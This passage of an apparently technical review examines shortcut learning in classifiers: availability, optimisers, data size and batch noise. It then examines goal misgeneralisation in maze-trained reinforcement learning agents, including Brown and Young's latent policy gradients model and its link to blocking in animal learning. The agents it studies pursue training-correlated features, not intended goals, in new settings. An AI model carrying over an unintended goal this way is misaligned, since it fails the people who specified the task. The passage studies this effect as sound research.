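The "core" feature in these data is more predictive than the shortcut but does not determine the label, so even the best possible classifier uses both. With predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 and the features' within-class correlation of 0.6, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. It is right in 90.7 per cent of cases, barely more than the core feature alone.

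Hermann and colleagues test each trained network on a 30-by-30 grid of combinations of shortcut and core values. They calculate how closely its answers follow the sign of the shortcut value and subtract how closely they follow the sign of the core value. The result, called reliance, is +1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the best classifier, so it excludes shortcut use that the statistics justify.

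When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, deep ReLU networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. One network that the paper plots in detail had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias grew with the number of layers in the trained network, and also when the researchers passed the core value through several layers of a random non-linear network.

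They then trained networks with a single hidden layer and changed only the activation function. Linear networks showed little bias, while networks with ReLU or tanh units showed a clear one. The networks minimised the squared loss on 3,200 examples with 100 inputs each, and unpenalised linear regression with more examples than weights does not favour the larger feature. The linear result therefore does not carry over to linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, and it does not contradict the linear models that rely on shortcuts, which were trained under different conditions.

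The same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two values, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to predict the label. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the square was more predictive. On Waterbirds, they kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and made the background more predictive. As they did so, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much more steeply than it would have for the best classifier. Enlarging the bird, turning the background grey or deleting parts of it all made the networks rely more on the bird. Enlarging the coin would be a comparable test in CoinRun.

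#### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks using the neural tangent kernel of a very wide network with one hidden layer. They write the network's prediction as a sum of the kernel's *eigenfunctions*, which are fixed patterns over the input space. They then change one feature's availability slightly and calculate how closely the new prediction aligns with the old one, ignoring the size of the predictions. A larger change in alignment means the network is more sensitive to that feature.

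For these data, a linear network's kernel has only one eigenfunction. Changing a feature's availability multiplies the prediction by a number, which the comparison ignores. The alignment therefore stays at 1, and the network is equally sensitive to both features. The ReLU kernel has two eigenfunctions, and a change in availability alters their proportions. If aᵢ is the availability of feature i, and μᵢ the number that sets its predictivity, the sensitivity to feature 1 exceeds the sensitivity to feature 2 by

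5670 · (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ · (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹.

The sign depends on which feature has the larger product aμ. The network can therefore rely more on a less predictive feature if that feature is sufficiently more available, as happened in the experiments.

The proof assumes that examples of the same class hardly differ, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The theorem is too weak to support Hermann and colleagues' conclusion that shortcut bias is inevitable in non-linear networks. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the alignment. For two equally strong features, making one of them 10 per cent larger lowers the alignment by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is far too little to explain a bias of 0.53.

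Equal sensitivity also does not mean equal use. The linear network's single eigenfunction weights feature i in proportion to aᵢ²μᵢ, so two equally predictive features contribute in the ratio of their squared availabilities, the same k² to 1 as in ridge regression without conflicting cases. The evidence that non-linearity increases shortcut bias therefore comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

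### The amount of data

How much data a network has can decide whether it keeps a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way of compressing the labels of a dataset. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a prediction rule and then encodes each label with its help. A label to which the rule gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. For N examples, the total cost is

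(bits to describe the rule) + N · (average bits per label).

A simple rule has a short description but may predict the labels less well. A more complex and more predictive rule gives the shorter total once N exceeds

N* = (extra bits to describe the complex rule) / (bits it saves per label).

If the complex rule predicts every label correctly and the shortcut gets a fraction q of them wrong, the complex rule saves H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per label, where H is the entropy. If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the switch to it comes at about 1,230 examples for q = 0.25, 3,490 for q = 0.05 and 12,380 for q = 0.01.

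Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.001 raises this threshold 41-fold. In the one-unit calculation for the XOR model, which rests on quite different assumptions, the same reduction lengthened training about 32-fold. With no conflicting cases, the complex rule saves nothing, so no amount of data justifies it. If agents learn in a similar way, training them on more of the original CoinRun levels will not make them go for the coin.

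Marty and colleagues call a rule simple if a network can learn it from few examples. To measure this, they create data in which only one feature is informative and train networks on increasing amounts of it. At each stage, they calculate how many more bits it takes to encode the next labels with the current network than with the fully trained one. The sum of these extra bits is the rule's description length. It depends on the network and the training method, but they can measure it before training on data that contain several features.

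Tests of the theory used images of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell digits below 5 from the others. In one experiment, the digit determined the label and its colour matched the label in 75 per cent of cases. Networks trained on little data used the colour, and networks trained on more data used the digit. This is the usual case, in which more data help because the core feature, here the digit, is the most predictive one.

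In another experiment, more data had the opposite effect. In this experiment, 15 per cent of the labels did not match the digit, so a network that used only the digit could be right at most 85 per cent of the time. The images came from two equally common environments in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour was useless by itself. But each image also carried one of 50 watermarks specific to its environment. A network that had memorised all 100 watermarks could work out the environment and then infer the label from the colour. Networks relied on the digit most at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, although these would be useless in a new environment. In this case, the simplicity bias kept networks relying on the digit until there were enough data to justify the more complex rule.

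Marty and colleagues varied feature reliability and the number of watermarks, and compared the dataset size at which the theory predicted a switch with the size at which it occurred. The two sizes had a correlation of 0.976 and were close in value. This is good evidence that one can measure beforehand which rule is "easier" and use the result to predict what a network will learn. The test was narrow, though, because the measurements and predictions concerned the same small network with two hidden layers, and each candidate rule used a separate set of features. Around the switch, the real networks mixed the features instead of changing abruptly from one to the other.

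A comparable measurement for CoinRun would be how much experience an agent needs to learn each goal on its own. But the description length of a classification rule does not include the effort of exploring a level, so the method would need some adaptation.

### The relative complexity of the features

Experimenters can also set a feature's complexity directly instead of measuring it by training. Qiu and colleagues did this in Boolean data (inputs of +1 or −1) by choosing how many inputs a feature combines. They found that easier spurious features delay learning of the core feature more.

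The number of inputs is an incomplete measure, because it also matters how the feature combines them. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, used a version of these data with *staircase* functions. A staircase function of d inputs is +1 if

x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d ≥ 0

and −1 otherwise. With eight inputs, the first input alone has a correlation of about 0.27 with the label, which gives gradient descent somewhere to start. Sparse parity with eight relevant inputs offers no such start. Two core features can therefore be equally complex by this count and still differ greatly in how easily a network learns them.

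### Adam and gradient descent

Vasudeva and colleagues used the staircase data to compare gradient descent with Adam, a common optimiser for large networks. Adam divides the average of a weight's recent gradients by their typical size. A weight with consistently small gradients can therefore move about as fast as one with large gradients.

The data had 50 inputs. The core feature was a staircase function of eight of them, and the spurious feature was a single input with a correlation strength of 0.9. A three-layer network reached a test accuracy of 89.6 per cent with SGD and 97.9 per cent with Adam. To find out what the hidden layers had learned, Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer to predict each feature. The network trained with Adam represented the core feature better, with a correlation between prediction and feature of 0.87, compared with 0.51 for SGD. It represented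 the spurious feature less well, with a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.78 for SGD.

They explain the difference with a theorem about two-dimensional data that resemble the 3-slab. The negative examples form one cluster on the left, and the positive examples form two clusters on the right, one above and one below the horizontal axis. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary has a kink and also uses the vertical coordinate.

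As in the slab theorem, the upper and lower clusters pull a hidden unit's vertical weight in opposite directions, so the gradient for that weight is small. Under gradient descent with very small steps, all units turn towards the horizontal axis, and the network learns a straight boundary. The theorem compares this with *sign descent*, a version of Adam that does not average over past steps. Sign descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so a weight with a small gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. Units with positive output weights then settle at 45 degrees above or below the axis, and the network learns a boundary with a kink.

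The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that keeps falling at a constant rate as the margin grows. The theorem for Adam with averaging covers only clusters that have shrunk to single points. The argument also depends on the coordinates, because sign descent treats each weight separately and the vertical feature benefits from having its own input. It is unclear whether the feature would benefit as much after a random rotation like the one in the experiments by Harshay Shah and colleagues.

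In this example, ignoring the vertical coordinate reduces accuracy only slightly. With ordinary training on a finite sample, Adam was only about 0.3 percentage points more accurate. The difference can be larger when a spurious feature stops predicting the label. Vasudeva and colleagues marked pictures of the digit 0 with a small red patch and pictures of 1 and 2 with a green one. When they swapped the colours at test time, accuracy was 66.6 per cent with SGD and 86 per cent with Adam.

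They also used the pictures that combine a handwritten digit with a vehicle, but this time the vehicle always matched the label and the digit usually did. The table gives the accuracy for the group of pictures where it was lowest.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit replaced by black | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Original pictures, last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

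Changing the optimiser to Adam reduced reliance on shortcuts but did not eliminate it. Networks trained with Adam did better on every test, but without retraining the last layer they still got most of the difficult cases wrong. Their hidden layers contained a useful core feature, but their answers still depended mainly on the shortcut. Adam also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

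### Muon and the strength of a feature

An optimiser that speeds up the learning of weak features can also help the network learn a weak spurious feature. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows this for Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model. Muon splits the proposed update to each weight matrix into its singular directions and gives all of them roughly the same size.

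In a two-layer linear network, this removes the order of learning that Saxe and colleagues derived. For a simplified version of Muon and starting weights close to zero, the learned part of a mode with strength s is

min(t², s).

All modes grow at the same rate until they reach full strength. A mode of strength s takes a time of √s to do so, so a mode of strength 0.25 takes half as long as one of strength 1. Under gradient descent, the weaker mode took about three times as long as the stronger one to reach half its full strength.

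Dragutinović and colleagues tested shortcut learning by adding a single bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, at a different place for each of the ten digits. During training, the pixel and the digit always agreed (q = 0). When they later disagreed, a convolutional network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, while one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. Making the pixel brighter reversed the ranking, and Muon then did better than SGD on pictures without the pixel.

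With the pixel at its normal brightness, SGD also did better than Adam. This contradicts the general claim that Adam is more robust to spurious features. However, the comparison uses each network's best accuracy at any point in training, measured on pictures without the pixel. A user who did not know about the pixel could not have chosen to stop training at that point.

Both sets of results make sense if the choice of optimiser mainly affects the feature that gradient descent would learn late. Adam and Muon help the network learn the weaker feature sooner, whether that is the core feature or the shortcut. Choosing the safer optimiser therefore requires knowing which feature is stronger.

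The experiment also shows that the same network can seem to confirm or contradict a simplicity bias, depending on how "simple" is defined. A rule that responds to a pixel at a fixed place needs only a linear function, so it is simple by the measure that Harshay Shah and colleagues use. It is probably also simple in the sense of Marty and colleagues, because a network should need few examples to learn ten fixed positions. But Dragutinović and colleagues use "simplicity bias" for the tendency to learn the strongest modes first. A faint pixel contributes little to an image, while a digit covers many pixels, so by this definition SGD's simplicity bias favours the digit. Hermann and colleagues would describe the digit as more available.

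Treating all features equally can also hurt generalisation when no feature is spurious. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats that all represented the same four numbers. The network saw 14 of the 49 combinations in training. With SGD, it learned a common representation and handled the unseen combinations too, but with simplified Muon it memorised the training combinations and failed on the others. Learning the strongest pattern first can therefore lead a network to a general rule as well as to a shortcut.

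### Small batches and noise

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) claim that training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while the gradient noise from small batches favours core features.

The analysis uses evolutionary game theory and treats each training example as a player. The example's strategy is the subnetwork that its gradient mainly trains, either the one for the core feature or the one for the shortcut. Its payoff is the reduction in its own loss. The strategy with the higher payoff becomes more common, and a few examples change strategy at random.

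The payoffs depend on how much training each subnetwork has already had. For example, take a network that has trained the shortcut subnetwork to a level of 0.4 and the core subnetwork not at all. Let each strategy affect the other subnetwork half as strongly as its own. The formula by Li and colleagues then gives these payoffs:

| An example's strategy | Payoff when the others train the core subnetwork | Payoff when the others train the shortcut subnetwork |
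|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Shortcut | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The payoff is highest when all examples train the core subnetwork. But if only half do, the core strategy yields 0.3 on average and the shortcut strategy 0.45. The core strategy yields more only when over 57 per cent of the examples follow it. A small batch can exceed this share by chance even if the whole dataset does not, which is a plausible reason why small batches might help. Li and colleagues derive that, in the long run, full-batch training leads to the shortcut strategy and mini-batch training to the core strategy.

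In their experiment on coloured digits, smaller batches did reduce the shortcut bias, while adding random noise to the images increased it. They give a separate theorem for the effect of noise on the matrix of similarities between examples. If a feature contributes a pattern of strength β to this matrix and the noise has strength σ, the pattern is lost when β is no larger than σ. Otherwise, the corresponding direction in the noisy matrix has a squared overlap of 1 − σ²/β² with the original pattern. At σ = 1, a feature of strength 3 keeps an overlap of 0.89, while one of strength 1.2 keeps 0.31. Noise therefore harms the core feature more if it is the weaker one.

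#### Comparison with the XOR theorem

The XOR theorem contradicts the claim that mini-batch SGD always favours the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network trains on mini-batches, and it still gets almost all conflicting cases wrong. This is possible because the XOR network does not satisfy three assumptions of the game:

- Both subnetworks already exist when the game begins. In the XOR model, every hidden unit contributes to the shortcut after the first phase of training, so there is no core subnetwork for the examples to reinforce.
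- Both strategies have equally strong gradients. In the XOR model, the pull towards the core feature is much weaker from the start.
- The angle between each strategy's gradient and the network's update stays constant. In the XOR model, the combined gradient for the core feature shrinks as the shortcut grows.

The first assumption is the most serious problem, because the game describes competition between two existing subnetworks and leaves out the stage at which the network first learns the core feature. Small batches may well affect this competition, but in the simulations of the XOR model, separate core units formed even with batches of 5,000 examples.

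The XOR theorem does not refute the observation that smaller batches reduce shortcut bias, because it requires large batches, which keep the noise low. It also describes the network at one point in training, while the game concerns the long run, and the two models use different losses. Training on the XOR data with much smaller batches would be a more direct test. The existing evidence is mixed, because the networks trained by Harshay Shah and colleagues kept using the noisy linear feature even after a search over batch sizes.

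Li and colleagues also use a broader definition of "shortcut", in which a feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies on it more than on the other. They prove that, when a core feature exists, any classifier that gets some but not all cases right has a shortcut in this sense. The definition therefore includes mistakes unrelated to an easy feature. Their analysis of training covers only shortcuts that the network learns early.

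### The conditions compared

In the table, "derived" means that the result follows mathematically from a simplified description of the network or its training, and "observed" means that it was seen in trained networks. Several of the observed effects come from one architecture or one artificial task.

| Condition | Effect on the shortcut | Model or experiment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger spurious feature, at equal predictivity | Stronger | Generated data and images (Hermann and colleagues) | Observed; direction derived for an approximate ReLU kernel |
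| ReLU or tanh units instead of linear ones | Stronger | One hidden layer, squared loss (Hermann and colleagues) | Observed |
| More layers | Stronger | ReLU networks on generated data (Hermann and colleagues) | Observed |
| Ridge penalty | Can be stronger | Linear regression (Bombari and Mondelli) | Proved |
| More conflicting cases | Weaker or shorter-lived | XOR model (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | Derived for one unit; observed in simulations |
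| More data, core feature most predictive | Weaker | Coloured digits (Marty and colleagues) | Derived for ideal compression; observed |
| More data, complex unreliable cue most predictive | Stronger reliance on that cue | Digits with watermarks (Marty and colleagues) | Derived for ideal compression; observed |
| Simpler spurious feature | Longer delay of the core feature | Boolean data (Qiu and colleagues) | Observed |
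| Adam instead of SGD | Weaker in most tests, but stronger with a faint pixel | Staircase data and images (Vasudeva and colleagues); digits with a pixel (Dragutinović and colleagues) | Observed; kinked boundary proved for sign descent on data without a shortcut |
| Muon instead of SGD | Stronger with a faint pixel, weaker with a bright one | Digits with a pixel (Dragutinović and colleagues) | Observed; equal learning rates proved for simplified Muon in linear networks |
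| Smaller batches | Weaker | Evolutionary game and coloured digits (Li and colleagues) | Derived if both subnetworks already exist; observed |
| Noise added to the images | Stronger | Coloured digits (Li and colleagues) | Observed; loss of weak patterns proved for a noisy similarity matrix |

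## A tractable model of which goal a reinforcement learner carries over

Models of classifiers do not predict which goal an agent will pursue in a new situation. In May 2026, Brown and Young published experiments and a mathematical model that address this question. They trained 298 agents to reach objects in mazes, then offered each one pairs of mostly unfamiliar objects and recorded where it went. Their model, *latent policy gradients*, predicts these choices from a description of the training. It has ten hidden variables, while each agent's network has 4.8 million weights, and its simplest cases can be worked out by hand.

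### The maze experiments

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which any cell is a wall with probability 0.2. The agent and the goal object start in random free cells, and the agent sees the maze as a small colour picture. Because the layout and positions keep changing, the agent has to recognise the object by its colour or shape. It cannot learn to go to a fixed place, as the CoinRun agents could.

The training objects were black, red or blue, and shaped like a cross, a plus sign, a diamond or a ring. The tests added the colour green and two shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond, which makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each pair was one test environment, where the agent could reach either object or the episode could end first.

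Some agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross. Others trained on one goal and then continued with the same network on a second. Some training stages also included a distractor, a second object that was not the goal. All agents used the same convolutional architecture and the policy-gradient algorithm PPO.

Without a distractor, colour and shape always go together in a single training stage, so the conflict share q is zero. An agent that looks for crosses and an agent that looks for red things both reach every red cross. They behave differently when they have to choose between a blue cross and a red ring.

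### What the agents preferred

Brown and Young first checked whether each agent's choices were coherent. They gave every object an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. If object A scores 400 points more than object B, the odds that the agent chooses A over B are 10 to 1. They also rated the option "neither object" and set its score to zero.

For each agent, they fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. They could not have predicted choices this well if agents often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. One number per object summarised most of an agent's choices, even though half the objects never appeared in any agent's training.

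On average, shape influenced these preferences more than colour did, but individual features differed a lot. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond had a strong preference for red and only a weak one for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence of all the training features, and agents trained on black objects relied on shape instead.

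Agents trained in two stages also kept preferences from the first stage. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal had much higher scores than in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent that had learned to reach a red object of another shape and then trained on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of the goals therefore changed the result. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature.

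The training curves suggest why. When the goal changed, an agent's reward usually fell and then recovered quickly. In some cases it did not fall, because the new object had a feature that the agent already pursued. Such an agent succeeded from the start of the second stage, so training had little to correct.

### Latent policy gradients

The model describes an object by a list φ that contains a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for every other feature. The hidden variables form a second list, w. A *saliency matrix* S connects the two, and the value of the object is

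v = φ · Sw.

If S is diagonal, each feature i has its own saliency sᵢ and has value sᵢwᵢ. The value of a red cross is then the value of red plus the value of cross. Off-diagonal entries let training on one feature change the value of another. Brown and Young observed this effect and call it *feature confusion*.

The agent reaches a single object with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). If there are two objects with values v_a and v_b, it goes to the first with probability

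e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

Training in the model is gradient ascent on p + τh(p), where p is the probability of reaching the goal and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, which is largest when success and failure are equally likely. The constant τ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without the entropy term, the value of the goal would grow forever.

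The slope of h(p) is log((1 − p)/p), which is equal to −v. The slope of the whole objective with respect to p is therefore 1 − τv, and the chain rule gives

dw/dt = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

The factor p(1 − p) is always positive and affects only the speed of learning. It slows learning when the agent almost never reaches the goal and so has too few successes to learn from. The hidden variables always move along the direction Sᵀφ, and they stop when v = 1/τ.

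All settings of w that give the goal the value 1/τ lie on a *hyperplane*, which is the equivalent of a flat surface in ten dimensions. The direction Sᵀφ is perpendicular to it. Training thus moves w to the nearest point of the hyperplane, an operation called projection:

new w = old w + (1/τ − old v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² · Sᵀφ.

Training changes the hidden variables as little as possible while giving the goal its target value. A second stage projects the result of the first onto the hyperplane of the second goal. This formula assumes that there is no distractor and that training runs until the changes stop. For their predictions, Brown and Young simulated 100 gradient steps per stage.

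### An example with two stages

Suppose every shape has a saliency of 2, every colour has a saliency of 1, the target value 1/τ is 5, and all hidden variables start at zero. For a red cross, Sᵀφ has the entries 2 for cross and 1 for red, so its squared length is 2² + 1² = 5. The object's value has to rise from 0 to 5. Dividing that rise by the squared length gives 5/5 = 1, so the hidden variables become 1 times the entries of Sᵀφ, which is 2 for cross and 1 for red. Multiplying by the saliencies again gives a value of 4 for cross and 1 for red.

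A blue cross is now worth 4 and a red ring 1. Given a choice between them, the agent goes to the blue cross in 94 per cent of cases, the red ring in 5 per cent and neither in 2 per cent (the figures are rounded). The agent has a clear preference between the two features even though training never separated them.

Suppose the agent now continues training with the blue cross as its goal. It already values this object at 4, so only 1 is missing, and 1/5 = 0.2. The hidden variable for cross rises by 0.4 and the one for blue by 0.2. The value of cross goes from 4 to 4.8 and that of blue from 0 to 0.2. An agent that had trained on the blue cross from the start would value blue at 1.

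| Training | Cross | Red | Blue | Red cross | Blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Blue cross only | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The second stage does not change the value of red, so the two-stage agent prefers a red cross to a blue one, with odds of about 2 to 1, even though it was most recently rewarded for reaching blue crosses. If the second goal had been a blue ring, which shares no feature with the red cross, the agent would have ended with the same values whichever goal came first. Brown and Young observed this pattern.

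The 4-to-1 ratio between cross and red comes from the squares of the saliencies. Ridge regression without conflicting cases produces the same k² to 1 split, because it too keeps the weights as small as possible. For a single goal, the model is therefore a linear shortcut model whose output controls an agent's choices, with saliency in place of availability.

In Brown and Young's model, once the goal has reached its target value, the gradient is zero and further training no longer changes the division between colour and shape. The model therefore implies that longer training would not make saliency matter less. Brown and Young suggest that it might, and mention research on networks that find a more general solution after training for much longer.

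#### Distractors

A distractor can break the tie between colour and shape. Suppose that the goal is still a red cross but the maze also contains a red ring. Going to the nearest red object now sometimes leads to the wrong one, so this is a conflicting case. In the model, the gradient becomes proportional to

(1 − p_goal) · Sᵀφ_goal − p_distractor · Sᵀφ_distractor.

Both objects are red, so the two terms partly cancel for the red feature. The remainder is proportional to 1 − p_goal − p_distractor, the probability that the agent reaches neither object. With the saliencies from the example, cross at first gains value eight times as fast as red, compared with four times as fast without the distractor. As the agent learns to reach one of the objects reliably, red almost stops gaining value.

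In the model, a distractor is present either throughout a stage or not at all. The model therefore has no direct equivalent of the small share of conflicting levels that changed the CoinRun agents' behaviour.

### Blocking in animal learning

Psychologists found a similar effect in rats much earlier. Leon Kamin gave rats a foot shock after one stimulus, A, and they learned to expect it. He then presented A together with a new stimulus, B, followed by the same shock. The rats learned very little about B, an effect known as *blocking*.

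The best-known explanation is the theory that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. As Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, describe it, the associative strength of a stimulus changes on each trial by

ΔV = αβ(λ − V_T).

Here α depends on the salience of the stimulus and β on the shock or other reinforcer. λ is the highest strength that this reinforcer can support, and V_T is the combined strength of all the stimuli present. If A has already brought V_T close to λ, then λ − V_T is close to zero and B gains almost no strength. Earlier theories compared λ with the strength of each stimulus by itself, so they could not explain why A reduces learning about B.

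With a diagonal saliency matrix, the value of feature i in the maze model changes at the rate

sᵢ² · τp(1 − p) · (1/τ − v).

This is the Rescorla-Wagner equation with α = sᵢ², β = τp(1 − p), λ = 1/τ and V_T = v, except that β is not constant here, because it depends on how often the agent succeeds. In the example, cross corresponds to A and blue to B. Blocking is only partial because the first goal was also red, and red accounted for 1 of the 5 available units of value. If cross alone had had a value of 5, blue would have gained nothing.

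An equation of this form appears whenever a prediction is the sum of several contributions and learning corrects its error, so the match does not show that the agents learn as rats do. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) lists applications from social psychology to colour aftereffects.

Psychology also offers a rival explanation of blocking that may matter for agents. Pearce and Hall (1980) cite a division between theories in which the reinforcer loses its effect, such as Rescorla and Wagner's, and theories in which the stimulus does. In Nicholas Mackintosh's theory, by contrast with Rescorla and Wagner's, animals pay less attention to a stimulus that predicts the reinforcer less well than the other stimuli present, so α falls. Pearce and Bouton find experimental support for both accounts and conclude that blocking probably has several causes.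 They also describe evidence that α changes with experience, because animals that have repeatedly met a stimulus on its own are slower to learn about it later.

Brown and Young keep the saliency matrix fixed during training, so in their model the only cause of blocking is the small remaining error. But they acknowledge that their results also fit other explanations, including gradient starvation and a loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn as training goes on. To separate these explanations, one could take an agent whose learning about blue had been blocked and give it a task solvable only by colour. If the small error alone caused the blocking, the agent should now learn about blue at the normal speed. If the network has become less responsive to blue, it should learn more slowly.

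### How well the model fits

Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 numbers to all 298 agents: 55 entries of the saliency matrix, τ, and a common starting value for the hidden variables. They measured error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted frequencies of the three outcomes (first object, second object, neither). The divergence is zero for a perfect prediction. The table compares the model with several variants.

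| Version | All data | Held-out training sequences | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds pairs of features, diagonal S | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| Diagonal S | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
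| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The full model had the lowest error in every test, and it did almost as well on training sequences it had not been fitted to. It predicted the preferred object correctly in 88 per cent of cases, or 79 per cent when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Part of the model's success therefore comes from predicting whether an agent will reach a particular object at all.

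The version that uses only the last stage performs poorly, which is strong evidence that earlier training matters. The evidence that the order of training matters is much weaker. Ignoring the order raises the error on held-out sequences by about 1 per cent, which is less than the standard error. The increase is larger, about 9 per cent, when the model predicts two-stage agents from one-stage agents.

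The worked example shows why order makes so little difference. If an agent trains on the red cross and the blue cross together, the model gives cross a value of 4.4 and each colour 0.56. If it trains on the red cross first, the values are 4.8 for cross, 1 for red and 0.2 for blue. Most choices depend on the cross, so both versions predict them about equally well. When the goals have no feature in common and S is diagonal, the two versions agree completely.

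The good overall fit is therefore weak support for blocking, because even the version of the model that ignores training order predicts that blue will be worth less than it would be after training on the blue cross alone. The direct comparisons between agents trained in opposite orders are better evidence, and Brown and Young write that their model perhaps does not yet fully capture the effects of order.

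The example also overstates how decisive the agents were. The fitted τ is 0.698, which puts the target value at 1.43 instead of 5, and the fitted starting values are slightly negative. With all the fitted parameters, an agent trained on a red cross chooses a blue cross over a red ring with odds of about 7 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 in the example, and it reaches neither in a third of cases. Blocking is still visible, because after further training on the blue cross this agent values blue at −0.75, whereas an agent trained only on the blue cross values it at about 0.

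Any model that adds separate values for colour and shape has a minimum error. Brown and Young estimated this minimum at 0.125 by fitting the feature values directly to each agent's choices. The error fell to 0.092 when they gave each agent a separate value for every object, so some agents must have valued particular combinations more or less than the sum of the separate feature values. Adding pairs of features to the model with a diagonal matrix reduced its error, but nobody has reported adding them to the model with the full matrix.

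### Where the saliencies come from

Brown and Young fitted the saliencies to the behaviour the model is supposed to explain. In the fitted matrix, the strengths are 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond, on the scale of squared saliencies. These values agree with the finding that agents trained on red crosses look for crosses and agents trained on red diamonds look for red things, but they do not explain why a cross is more salient than a diamond. To predict how agents would respond to a new shape, one would first have to train or test agents with it.

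The same 57 numbers also predict new sequences of familiar goals, so the model does more than restate the data. But it only partly meets the requirement that one can measure in advance which feature is "easier". Applying the single-feature test by Marty and colleagues to colours and shapes, before training any agent on both, would show whether the test predicts the saliencies.

A fitted saliency can also combine several causes. Black may have a low saliency because the network has trouble separating a black object from the black walls (low availability), or because black also marks walls and so is an unreliable sign of a goal (low predictivity). Researchers could distinguish these causes by changing the colour of the walls or by looking inside the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) took the second approach, examining how a maze agent from the experiments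 of Koch and colleagues represented its goals, and found that the agent pursued more than one.

The preference for shape may not extend to other agents. Brown and Young attribute it to the convolutional network, a type that other researchers have also found to favour shape over colour. They tested only one such network, with one algorithm in one kind of maze. They note that methods that learn the value of each action, instead of adjusting a policy directly, remain untested.

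Koch and colleagues found the opposite preference in their maze agents, which were also convolutional. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined this result with more than 1,000 agents. The agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In the original mazes, shrinking the picture for the network made lines invisible about half of the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built simpler mazes without this flaw, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem.

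They traced much of the preference to the way a computer encodes colour. A picture has red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. When the researchers replaced the red line in the test with a green one, many agents chose the green line over the yellow gem. These agents seemed to prefer shape, but they had probably learned to respond to the green channel. Brown and Young used pure red, green and blue, each of which appears in only one channel, so this overlap could not occur in their mazes. The finding still shows that the features a network uses may differ from those a researcher lists.

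In the same experiments, chance affected which feature an agent preferred. Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the training 100 times and changed only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the training mazes. Some agents then preferred the object with the trained colour and others the one with the trained shape, and most remained competent. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well.

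Brown and Young trained each of their agents with only one seed. They argue that the large number of similar training sequences makes up for this, which is reasonable for average effects such as the influence of shape. But the model gives the same prediction for every agent with the same training history. If two such agents can end up with different goals, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, the model can't predict both correctly with any choice of saliencies. Finding out how much of the model's remaining error comes from such differences would require training several agents on each sequence.

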